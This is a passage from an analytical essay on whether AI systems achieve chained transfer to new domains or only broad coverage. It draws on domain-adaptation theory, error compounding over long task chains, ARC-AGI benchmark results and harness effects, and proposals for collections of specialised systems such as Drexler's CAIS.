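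The theorem also covers only one step. System B could add the new task to its earlier ones and repeat the process, but a 101st task barely changes the first term and doesn't help with tasks that depend on different features. Work of this kind therefore makes it reasonable to expect R to be above zero among closely related tasks, but it doesn't show that R is near 1.

### What theory supports about a chain

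In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a program to tell male from female students in American high school yearbook photographs. They trained it on labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935, and it was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years. Its accuracy fell to 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973, after fashions and cameras had changed.

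The researchers then tried self-training, in which a program labels new photographs itself and learns from its own labels. Training directly on the photographs from 1969 to 1973 raised accuracy only to 77%. Training gradually, through 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between, raised it to 84%. Each change was small enough that most of the program's labels stayed correct, so it could learn from them before the next change. Here a series of small steps produced higher accuracy than one large step, as the argument for chainable transfer requires.

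Self-training can also fail badly. Kumar and colleagues proved that the program's loss, a measure of error between 0 and 1, grows at most exponentially with the number of steps. They also constructed a case in which it grows exponentially, doubling every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data. In that case, a starting loss of 0.01 would reach 0.5 within 14 steps.

Wang and colleagues later found a more encouraging bound:

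starting error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

T is the number of steps, n is the number of unlabelled examples at each step, and Δ is the average distance between one domain and the next. O leaves out constants, and Õ also leaves out logarithms. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), which contains a later version of this bound, describes TΔ as the length of the path from the first domain to the last. The error now grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. This is consistent with the bad case, because the error each step adds depends on the size of the change and can be large.

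The bound also implies a best number of steps. With too few steps, the jumps are too large or the program has too little data along the way, but each additional step adds some error. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in experiments, including one on the yearbook photographs.

This only partly supports the case for System B. In the yearbook experiment, the program answers the same question at every step, and people put the intermediate photographs in order for it. The program follows a single path, whereas R in the model counts new tasks, which can branch in several directions. None of these theorems implies that mastering one domain will open at least one more, which is what System B would need for unlimited growth.

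### Errors that compound and steps that someone tests

Errors grow in self-training because it builds on steps that nobody has checked. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time and any failure ruins the rest, the whole sequence succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Critics of long chains of reasoning or learning often have a calculation like this in mind.

If someone instead tests each step before the next begins, and the system can retry after a failure, a step with a 10% failure rate takes 1/0.9 attempts on average. Ten steps then take about 11 attempts, and the sequence always finishes. The failure rate adds about one attempt, whereas without testing and retries it makes the system nearly useless.

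For unchecked steps, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a system gets each step right with probability p, it has even odds of finishing a chain of about 7 steps when p is 90%, 69 steps when p is 99%, and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore let a system complete chains ten times longer with the same odds.

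The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant by asking language models to keep a running total of numbers that they looked up in a list. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in one set fell below 50% accuracy for the whole task within 15 turns. These models made more mistakes when the record in front of them contained their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

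What happens in realistic work is less clear. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might face the same risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete 80% of tasks lasting about 20 minutes. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

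Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish this. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the tasks still in progress will look less and less likely to fail even when the risk within each one is constant. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent errors a "useful null model" rather than an established law. They cite long simulations of running a vending-machine business in which agents mostly did well but sometimes went completely off track and rarely recovered.

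The optimistic figure of 11 attempts also assumes, among other things, that a second attempt has the same 90% chance of success as the first. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding from data collected by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. A failure is therefore often a sign that the task is beyond the agent and that trying again will not help. In the branching model, a domain where this happens counts as one that System B cannot reach.

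The other assumption is that the test is reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a system can do without an outside test. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes just over a million moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate call to a small language model and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system made every move correctly.

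If the right answer has a probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p = 0.9 and k = 3, each step succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Ten steps would then succeed 98.6% of the time and take about 37 calls, compared with 11 attempts if a perfect test were available. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. *LEAD* (2026), which also studies long sequences of simple steps, likewise concludes that systems have to break a task into parts to remain stable.

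Voting is much less promising for unfamiliar domains. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy, and the model already got almost every move right. In a new domain, a system might make the same mistake every time, and voting would then select that mistake. Chen and colleagues report that systems do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking themselves without outside evidence. A long chain of transfer therefore seems most feasible where an independent test is quick and easy to run, such as a program that checks a mathematical proof. It will be slower where the only real test is to treat patients and wait.

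### Counting value instead of domains

The model so far counts domains, but people want capabilities for the value they provide. An alternative is to divide the value AI could provide into foreseen value, from tasks people can list today, and unforeseen value, from tasks they can't.

Suppose System A captures 90% of the foreseen value and none of the unforeseen value, while System B captures 50% and 30% respectively. If u is the unforeseen share of all value, the systems achieve:

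System A: 0.9 × (1 − u)

System B: 0.5 × (1 − u) + 0.3 × u

System B captures more value than System A only when 0.3u is greater than 0.4(1 − u), where u is the unforeseen share of all value. That requires u to be greater than 4/7, or about 57%. If 20% of all value is unforeseen, System A captures 72% of the total and System B captures 46%. If 60% is unforeseen, System A captures 36% and System B captures 38%.

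These percentages are as arbitrary as the earlier values of R, but they help to show that System B's main problem is its low share of the foreseen value. If it doubled its share of the unforeseen value to 60%, it would win when u was above 40%. If it kept the original 30% but captured 80% of the foreseen value, it would win when u was above 25%. A system that adapts well but does ordinary work badly is therefore the better choice only if the future is very unpredictable.

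Nobody can measure u, though it probably depends on how far ahead one looks. A hospital choosing software for next year can list nearly everything it will need, but someone planning for the next fifty years cannot. The share may also differ between benefits. People already know they want a cure for Alzheimer's, but finding one might depend on skills nobody has thought to list.

### What the model leaves out

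Real domains differ greatly in value, which can favour either system. System A's makers can choose its 1,000 domains and will presumably start with the most valuable, whereas System B reaches whichever domains happen to be close to what it has learned. But a single domain that System B reaches by chance could be worth more than everything on System A's list.

System B's failed attempts also use resources. If it tries three neighbours of each domain it masters, with a 30% chance of success each time, it makes 3,000 attempts on its way to 1,000 domains, and 2,100 of them fail. Whether this takes fewer resources than building 900 more specialists depends on how much each attempt and each specialist requires. The model also leaves out forgetting. If learning new domains makes System B worse at old ones, 1,000 is the number of domains it has mastered at some point, and it may be able to use fewer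 at any one time.

The formula for the total also ignores time. System A has all its capabilities on the first day. At R = 0.9, System B has 570 after seven steps. If each step takes a year, System B will be well behind for years. That delay may be acceptable in basic research but not in an emergency.

The model assumes that System A's list of skills never grows, and its most important omission may be the engineers who would extend that list. If they enable System A to capture 10% of the unforeseen value in the earlier example, System B wins only when u is above two-thirds, instead of four-sevenths. If they raise System A's share to 30%, System B can never win, because it is no better on unforeseen tasks and still worse on the others. Engineers could improve System B too, but the comparison is then between two combinations of people and machines, and System B's transfer adds value only where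 it gets to a new domain sooner, more cheaply or more reliably than the engineers would have.

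## Do current AI systems transfer to new domains, or do they only cover many?

In the branching model, System B's prospects depend on R, the average number of new domains that each mastered domain opens. Tests of real systems give three grades of evidence about R, all indirect. The weakest is coverage, where a system does well on many kinds of task that its training probably included. The stronger grades are one-step transfer, to a kind of task that the training did not include, and chained transfer.

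### Many familiar tasks

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure coverage. For example, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the programming test FrontierSWE v2 and 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Developers train their models heavily for both kinds of work, so these scores are a poor guide to how a model would handle unfamiliar work.

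According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and built a working operating system in eight days, directing more than 1,000 helper agents. The project took a long series of dependent steps, since each part had to fit the earlier ones. It did not necessarily require transfer to a new domain, because people have written many operating systems and published the code of several.

For a while, models that covered many subjects did badly on unfamiliar puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, notes that language models score above 90% on many parts of MMLU, a set of exam questions from dozens of subjects, but below 20% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. The survey concludes that breadth of knowledge and the ability to reason about new problems are "orthogonal", or independent of each other. In July 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%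 on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The higher score could mean that models had become better at unfamiliar puzzles, or that this kind of puzzle was no longer unfamiliar to them.

### How a new puzzle becomes a familiar one

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025. Memorised answers don't help, because every puzzle has its own rule and the official test puzzles are secret. Solving a puzzle is evidence of one-step transfer, provided the system has not practised on very similar ones.

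Progress was slow and then very fast. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best systems scored 3.0% on the newer puzzles as of May 2025, and it treats any score below 5% as probably noise. Fourteen months later, Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the benchmark, suspects that some of this progress comes from coverage. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could achieve that coverage without seeing the secret puzzles. A model writes new puzzles of the same type and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, most of the secret puzzles closely resemble a puzzle in the training data.

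The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC has its own convention for which colour each number represents. The foundation's instructions to Gemini mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet in its reasoning the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Its training data must have included ARC material, probably a lot of it. It is unknown how much of its score depended on this. The foundation acknowledges that the exposure may have been incidental, and public ARC puzzles have been on the web for years.

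Keeping test tasks secret solves only part of this contamination problem, because a developer who knows the test's format can still produce unlimited practice material. In Baxter's terms, that material is more tasks from the same environment. The foundation concludes that designers now have to make secret tasks different in kind from the public ones.

### What a player faces in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo key and a mouse click. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Moves have no time limit.

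The designers relied only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that they can fall or bounce, and that some of them pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, two games with 100-line solutions would be too similar if one 100-line program could solve both.

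Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what earlier levels taught. For example, the player might first discover that a key rotates a bar, then that a rotated bar opens a gate, and later have to open several gates in the right order while something else moves. Winning the first level of a new game is therefore evidence of one-step transfer, while winning the last is evidence of a short chain of transfers and of compositional generalisation (the ability to combine known parts in new ways), though only within one small game.

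Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", meaning the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, and the last 55 are reserved for a competition. The non-public games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

The foundation often states that humans can solve 100% of the games. It tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% figure therefore applies to people collectively, and a typical person would fail at some games.

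A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the number a fairly good human player took the first time they played the game. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

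Because of the squaring, a fairly competent system can still score low. A system that finished every level of every game with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score only 25%. People lose points in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is consistent with how the foundation chose its games and baseline.

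### Six months of scores

The best model at the March release scored 0.50% under the scoring in the foundation's April revision. By September the best score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | standard | semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | standard | semi-private | 7.8% |
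| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | standard | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | OpenAI's own | public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | standard | semi-private | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | provider's | semi-private | 99.9% |

Only rows with the same harness and games are comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

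The jump to 30.16% came with a change in how the model played. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections by itself. Opus 5 solved five environments that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes similar behaviour in Astra, which invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

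Astra scored 99.9%, so it must have finished every game. If it had missed only the last level of one five-level game, it would have lost a third of that game's score, or about 0.6 points of the total across 55 games. It must therefore have completed the levels that combine earlier lessons, including in games unlike the public ones.

Astra was also efficient. At its highest reasoning setting with the provider's harness, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could complete the games.

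This does not make Astra a more efficient learner than people in Chollet's full sense, which also takes earlier practice into account. The score counts only moves in the game, so it leaves out a model's training, how long a player thinks before each move, and the money spent. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

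### Where the adaptation happens

A harness shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. It also determines how much of the history remains available to the model. With the standard harness, Astra had only the notes it chose to carry forward. The provider's harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and replaced the history with a summary when it grew long, a step OpenAI calls "compaction".

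The foundation's harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and, once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest part. OpenAI found that Sol was working out each game from scratch every turn. When it kept its reasoning and its history was summarised, Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games and produced about a sixth as much text.

The effect of reasoning in Astra's runs fits this explanation. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 62.7% at the maximum setting. With the provider's harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning off. When the system keeps what it has already worked out, it seems to need much less reasoning for each move. Oddly, Astra scored only 17.5% at the low setting under the standard harness, half its score without reasoning.

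Astra's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release, so most of what it learns about a game is in the running record of that game. If part of that record is removed, Astra loses some of what it learned, even though the model is the same.

TNW's title nevertheless overstates the harness's contribution. OpenAI's July harness had the same two features, and Sol scored only 38.3% with it on the easier public games. Good memory seems necessary for a nearly perfect score, but it helps only a model that can work out the rules.

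For someone who wants the benefits of transfer, the 99.9% is the more relevant figure, because they will use the whole system, including the provider's memory features, and the provider's harness contains no advice about the games. There are still reasons to exclude those features from a test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the games came out, lists memory among the abilities they would require, which is a reason to make the model manage its own. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize also told OpenAI it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, which is sensible for comparing models.

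Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses that do contain human advice. The researchers could see only three of the public games, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation takes this as proof that such engineering does not carry over to unseen games. The harness did carry over to TR87, which was not one of the three, but nobody could have relied on it to do so. Some of the adaptation to TR87 also came from the researchers rather than the model.

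Methods that involve hardly any transfer can also solve unfamiliar games. A small neural network won a 2025 preview competition with a score of 12.58%. It learned by trial and error which actions would change the image on the screen, then explored as widely as possible to find a winning sequence. A success rate alone would not distinguish this approach from understanding the game, which is the reason for counting actions.

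### From conversation to robot arms

A newer result comes from robot control, which is much further from text than grid games are. On RoboDojo, a simulation in which a model controls a two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's statement that the model has become much better at controlling robots, even for tasks on which it "has never explicitly been trained". Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for robots.

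If this is right, it is one-step transfer, and a general system has beaten specialists at their own tasks. But the claim comes from the developer, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on related tasks. A model that has practised stacking simulated blocks has had useful practice for unscrewing a bottle cap, even if it was never explicitly trained to do that. The gap between the two Fable versions is hard to explain by coverage alone, because Fable 5.1 and Astra also had broad coverage and did less than half as well. Without Fable 5.2's training data, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it improved because of better general ability or more practice with robots.

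### Does practice in mathematics and code help elsewhere?

Developers now improve a model's reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. If the resulting skill transfers to law or medicine, R could be large for such models. Otherwise, developers will have to build practice material for each field.

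*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work only in domains where they already have enough knowledge and get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. It says human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way. On this account, reasoning models appear to spread from field to field because companies collect the knowledge and build tools to check answers wherever they expect a return, rather than because the models' reasoning transfers.

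The ARC puzzles offer some evidence of transfer. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in size and training data, while reasoning models score above 97%. The puzzles use coloured grids rather than mathematics or code, so the improvement could be transfer from those subjects. It could also come from practice on ARC-like puzzles, as Gemini's colour names suggest. A cleaner experiment would give one of two identical copies of a model extra training in mathematics, then compare both on an unrelated task such as summarising contracts. Comparing successive commercial models cannot replace this experiment because they differ in too many other ways.

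Astra's play with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs, is more direct evidence that coding skill can help elsewhere. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a route. It added a second program when it encountered combat and a third to predict how patrols would move, and it used another to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra used programming to master a game that was not about programming, which fits the definition of transfer.

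It also suggests how skill in a few domains might transfer to distant ones. Programming borders on every domain whose rules can be written down, so a system that is good at it may have an unusually high R. But this advantage depends on having such rules, and ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A program can simulate a patrolling guard much more accurately than it can simulate a jury or a tumour.

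### Whether the lesson lasts

The maze game is also the best evidence here of chained transfer, because each program built on knowledge from the earlier levels. The chain is a few steps long and ends with the game. To deliver the benefits attributed to AGI, a system would have to be able to use what it learned in one job in the next. Researchers call this continual learning, and the difficulty is adding lasting new skills without damaging old ones.

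A system could keep a lesson in its running record, in files such as Astra's notes and programs, or in its weights. The running record works well within a game, but it is limited in length, and summarising it loses detail. Files can last indefinitely, though ARC Prize describes Astra as building a custom set of tools for each game, which is different from drawing on one growing library. Weights can hold far more, and some ARC competitors adjust them during the test. The best competition entry in 2024 used this technique, called test-time training, to score 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. But it adapts the model to the current puzzle, and since every puzzle has its own rule, an adjustment for one should help little with the next.

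ARC-AGI-3 cannot show whether a system retains what it learns from one game to the next. The designers made the games to have little in common, so even a system with a perfect memory would gain little from having played the others. The benchmark is therefore a good test of one-step transfer, repeated 55 times, but unsuitable for testing long chains of transfer. A test of continual learning would need games that build on each other, so that the tenth is nearly impossible without lessons from the ninth.

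Hendrycks and colleagues named long-term memory storage as a critical deficit in the models of 2025. Retained reasoning and summaries have since made a large difference within a single task, but they don't change the model's weights. Lessons still reach the weights mostly because engineers collect new data and train the next version, so carrying them from one model to the next this way depends on people.

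### Two readings of the same scores

Coverage could explain these successes. On this view, companies have trained models on so much text, code and synthetic practice that hardly any task is unfamiliar, and what looks like transfer is a short step between things the model has already seen. In *AGI as Second Being*, Wang and Ji (2025) make the philosophical case that a system which answers questions in many fields by recombining old data has coverage without understanding. They think real intelligence would have to create new categories, reconcile them when they conflict, and remain accountable over time for its changes of mind.

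On the other reading, coverage this wide produces transfer. A learner that has to do thousands of different tasks may do best by acquiring methods that work for most of them, such as keeping track of objects or testing a guess before relying on it. Theory gives this some support. Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound improves when the earlier tasks are more diverse. In a theorem by Dhar and colleagues, studying n tasks together tightens the guarantee on a model's performance by a factor of about √n, or tenfold for 100 tasks. But like Baxter's result, this theorem covers only tasks from one environment.

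The simplest version of the coverage reading no longer fits the evidence. Astra's weights could not have contained the solution to a secret game unless the game had leaked, and the drop from 99.9% to 62.7% when the record was cut back indicates that Astra was learning the rules as it played. Wang and Ji wrote that models do not create their own categories, but Astra's improvised notation comes closer to this than anything Wang and Ji discuss.

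Even so, learning small grid games may itself be a skill that Astra acquired by practising on thousands of them. This would resemble the list entry "master unfamiliar games" from the subtraction test. Such a system might still be unable to learn anything that is not a game. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Observations that would tell them apart

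If what looks like transfer is only broad coverage, performance should fall steeply as tasks get further from anything in the training data, however well the system does on tasks close to that data. If broad coverage produces transfer, performance should fall slowly, and more training in one field should help in fields that developers have neglected. Testing either prediction requires knowing what the training data contained, and companies do not let outsiders inspect it.

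Examiners can partly get around this by testing models on things that did not exist when their training ended. OpenAI says Sol beat a daily challenge in the game Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and players have written at length about the original. A recent release date ensures that the exact task is new, but the task may still closely resemble older ones.

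Secret tests also lose their novelty with use. To test a commercial model, the foundation must send its semi-private games through the provider's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk of leaks. The public games reveal the format to everyone. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports more than a million games played, and ARC Prize records the models' reasoning along with their moves. These records help researchers study how models fail, but the public ones could also help developers train the next model. The foundation says it will discount scores that result from special preparation for its games, but it can do this only if it knows about the preparation.

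Examiners could check for chains with the control from the language example, by starting a fresh copy of a system at the fifth level of a game without the record of the first four. Comparing Astra's two harnesses is a rough version of this test, but the standard harness also removes what the model worked out a few moves earlier on the same level, so the 37-point gap combines the two effects.

The most informative experiment, which only a developer can run, is to train two models in the same way, except that one model's data contains no games or grid puzzles, and then test both on the secret games. If the model trained without games also scored well, its ability must have come from other domains, and R would be substantial over a considerable distance. If it scored close to the 0.50% of March 2026, Astra's success would be due mostly to practice on similar material, and a developer who wanted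 the same success in another field would first have to collect practice material for that field.

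## Can narrow systems working together replace a general one?

A developer who has to collect practice material for every field could use it to build a separate specialist for each field, then have the specialists work together. A group of narrow systems can finish a job that none of them could do alone. Whether the group can replace a general system depends on who or what divides the work, combines the results, and notices when the group lacks a skill. If people or a general model do these things, the group still relies on general ability from outside the specialists.

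### Services instead of minds

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes in detail how a collection of specialized systems could do everything people expect of AGI. Drexler suggests thinking about services instead of minds. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft. Large services use smaller ones. His term for a collection that can cover any task people want done is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

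The proposal relies on the distinction between learning and competence. The two usually go together in humans, but an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Separating them is normal in software. A company can release a fixed version of a system, gather experience from thousands of copies, and use that experience to train the next version centrally. A translation service therefore doesn't need the ability to learn chemistry, as long as another system can produce a chemistry service when a client wants one.

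Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Services cover this space like tiles. Broader services are larger tiles, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can yet perform.

When a request arrives, the system first looks for a service that fits it. It represents the request and each service as a vector, or list of numbers, and compares their directions. A common measure is:

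similarity = (q · k) / (|q| × |k|)

Here q is the request's vector and k is the service's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a result near 0 means they have little in common.

Suppose a request to label rocks in photographs of Mars has the vector (5, 12). A service that labels desert photographs, at (3, 4), has a similarity of 0.97. One that labels street scenes, at (4, 3), has a similarity of 0.86, and a translation service at (12, −5) has a similarity of zero. The request goes to the desert service. Real vectors have tens to thousands of entries, but the search can still be quick. Drexler cites an algorithm that the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products. It finds 100 close matches among more than 10 million vectors within milliseconds.

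If the desert service turns out to be bad at Martian rocks, a learning service trains a new specialist, perhaps starting from the desert service. The learning service is a large tile in the picture, but the first client has to wait for the training, and someone has to pay for it. If the learning service fails too, automated AI research searches for new network designs, training methods and data. It covers still more of the space, but it is slower and more expensive.

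Even a few gaps in coverage can cause long average delays. If, for illustration, 95% of requests match an existing service, 4% need a week of training and 1% need a year of research, the average wait is about four days, and the requests that need research account for more than nine-tenths of it. If the research took a month instead of a year, the average wait would fall to about 14 hours. A collection of services could therefore cover nearly every request and still be a poor substitute for an adaptable system if its research services were slow.

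### The "C" in CAIS and the "G" in AGI

Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is by definition "effectively equivalent" to the "G" in AGI. In his view, anyone who thinks an AGI could provide a service that CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for example as infeasible.

CAIS can produce new members, so it is not a breadth-only portfolio. It resembles the version of the subtraction test in which "master unfamiliar games" stays on the list of capabilities. CAIS is therefore not evidence that the benefits of AGI need only breadth. Drexler claims that a general capacity to develop new skills does not have to belong to a single agent with goals of its own.

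A collection of narrow systems could add new ones without any transfer if its learning service trained each one from scratch. Drexler expects more reuse. A service that nearly fits a task can be the starting point for one that fits it well, and a component trained for one purpose can serve similar purposes elsewhere, which he counts as a form of transfer. Research services can also improve the tools used to build later services. If each new system makes the next ones easier to build, the collection has chainable transfer even though no single system in it does. In the branching model, R would then be a property of the collection.

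### One drug and three arrangements

How much generality a group of specialized systems contains, and where, depends on how people arrange them. Suppose a company wants a drug for a kidney disease and has five excellent specialized systems. One ranks proteins as possible targets, and the others predict a protein's shape, design molecules that fit it, predict toxicity, and draft clinical trial plans. The job starts with a list of proteins suspected of a role in the disease and ends with a trial plan.

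The first specialist reports that a protein is unusually active in diseased kidneys, but not whether the protein causes the damage or is part of the body's attempt to repair it. The molecule designer therefore has no basis for choosing whether to block the protein or boost it. Later the toxicity specialist estimates a 2% risk of liver damage. That may be acceptable for patients who would otherwise die but not for people with mild symptoms, and deciding this falls outside both toxicology and trial design. The trial planner needs a measurement that would reveal a benefit within a year, which depends on what the protein does in the kidney. Most of these patients may also take a blood-pressure drug that the new molecule interferes with, in which case the work has to go back two steps.

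None of the specialist systems is responsible for connecting its work with that of the others. In the first arrangement, people coordinate a fixed set of these systems. A project leader asks whether the protein is a cause or a response, orders an experiment to settle it, and weighs the liver risk against the disease. She draws on earlier projects and may notice that the company needs a sixth specialist. People supply the generality, and the company does worse than it would with an AGI only where human speed, numbers or insight limits the work.

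Those limits can be severe. If the specialists need 4 days for one round of the work and the people need 10, making the specialists a hundred times faster only shortens the round from 14 days to just over 10. If each project leader can handle 3 drugs and the company has 30 leaders, it can develop only 90 drugs at a time, however many copies of the specialists it runs. But if a clinical trial then takes four years, saving ten days of coordination per round may hardly matter.

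Drexler thinks people can stay in charge without slowing everything down, because they can guide and monitor work without taking part in it. He applies this mainly to basic AI research, where experiments have little effect outside the computer. He thinks applications in the wider world, which would include drugs, need more careful management.

In the second arrangement, the set is still fixed, but an AI orchestrator replaces the project leader. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a financial example in which the orchestrator sends one agent to find market news and company filings, a second to extract figures such as revenue from the filings, and a third to write and run code that analyses the trends. The orchestrator then combines the results into a report that no single agent could have produced.

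For a routine job like this, the orchestrator can be nearly as narrow as the other systems, because the same steps work every quarter. For the kidney drug, it has to identify how the specialists' work fits together, which differs from project to project. That takes enough knowledge of biology, medicine and trials to recognise the need to check whether a protein is a cause of the disease or a response to it. An orchestrator that could do this for jobs nobody had prepared it for would have much of the generality that the specialists lack.

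A good orchestrator can do a lot with a fixed set of specialists. With 1,000 of them, there are almost a billion possible sequences of three different specialists. Nearly all are useless, and picking out the few that solve a new problem is a form of adaptation. The orchestrator could also save a successful sequence and use it as part of a longer one. But it cannot produce a skill that no combination of specialists provides. If the best treatment were a molecule that makes the cell destroy the protein, and no specialist could design such molecules, the orchestrator could at best report the problem.

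In the third arrangement, the set can build new specialists. It would detect that the skill was missing, find or generate training data, train and test a sixth specialist, and then continue work on the drug. CAIS is an example of this arrangement. The generality is partly in the orchestrator and partly in the services that develop new specialists.

| | Fixed set with people | Fixed set with a general orchestrator | Set that builds specialists |
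|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the joins | people | the orchestrator | the orchestrator |
| Who supplies a missing skill | people | people | development services |
| Where generality is | people | the orchestrator, and people for new skills | the orchestrator and development services |
| Main limit | human speed, numbers and insight | skills already in the set | time, data and tests for each new specialist |

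People can also be part of a group without being the source of its generality. Tomašev and colleagues describe groups in which AI agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow tasks, such as laboratory work or an expert opinion. They concede that including people may seem to make the idea trivial, since almost any system could do anything with enough human help, but they focus on how much the people decide. A chemist who follows an agent's mixing instructions contributes skill and labor, but not the ability to handle whatever comes up, which the project leader provides in the first arrangement.

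### Societies of domain-specific models

A more recent proposal combines the second and third arrangements. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build "societies" of small language models, each with superhuman skill in one field, instead of ever larger general models. A small general-purpose model receives the user's request, prompts the user to clarify it if necessary, divides it into parts and sends each part to a specialist.

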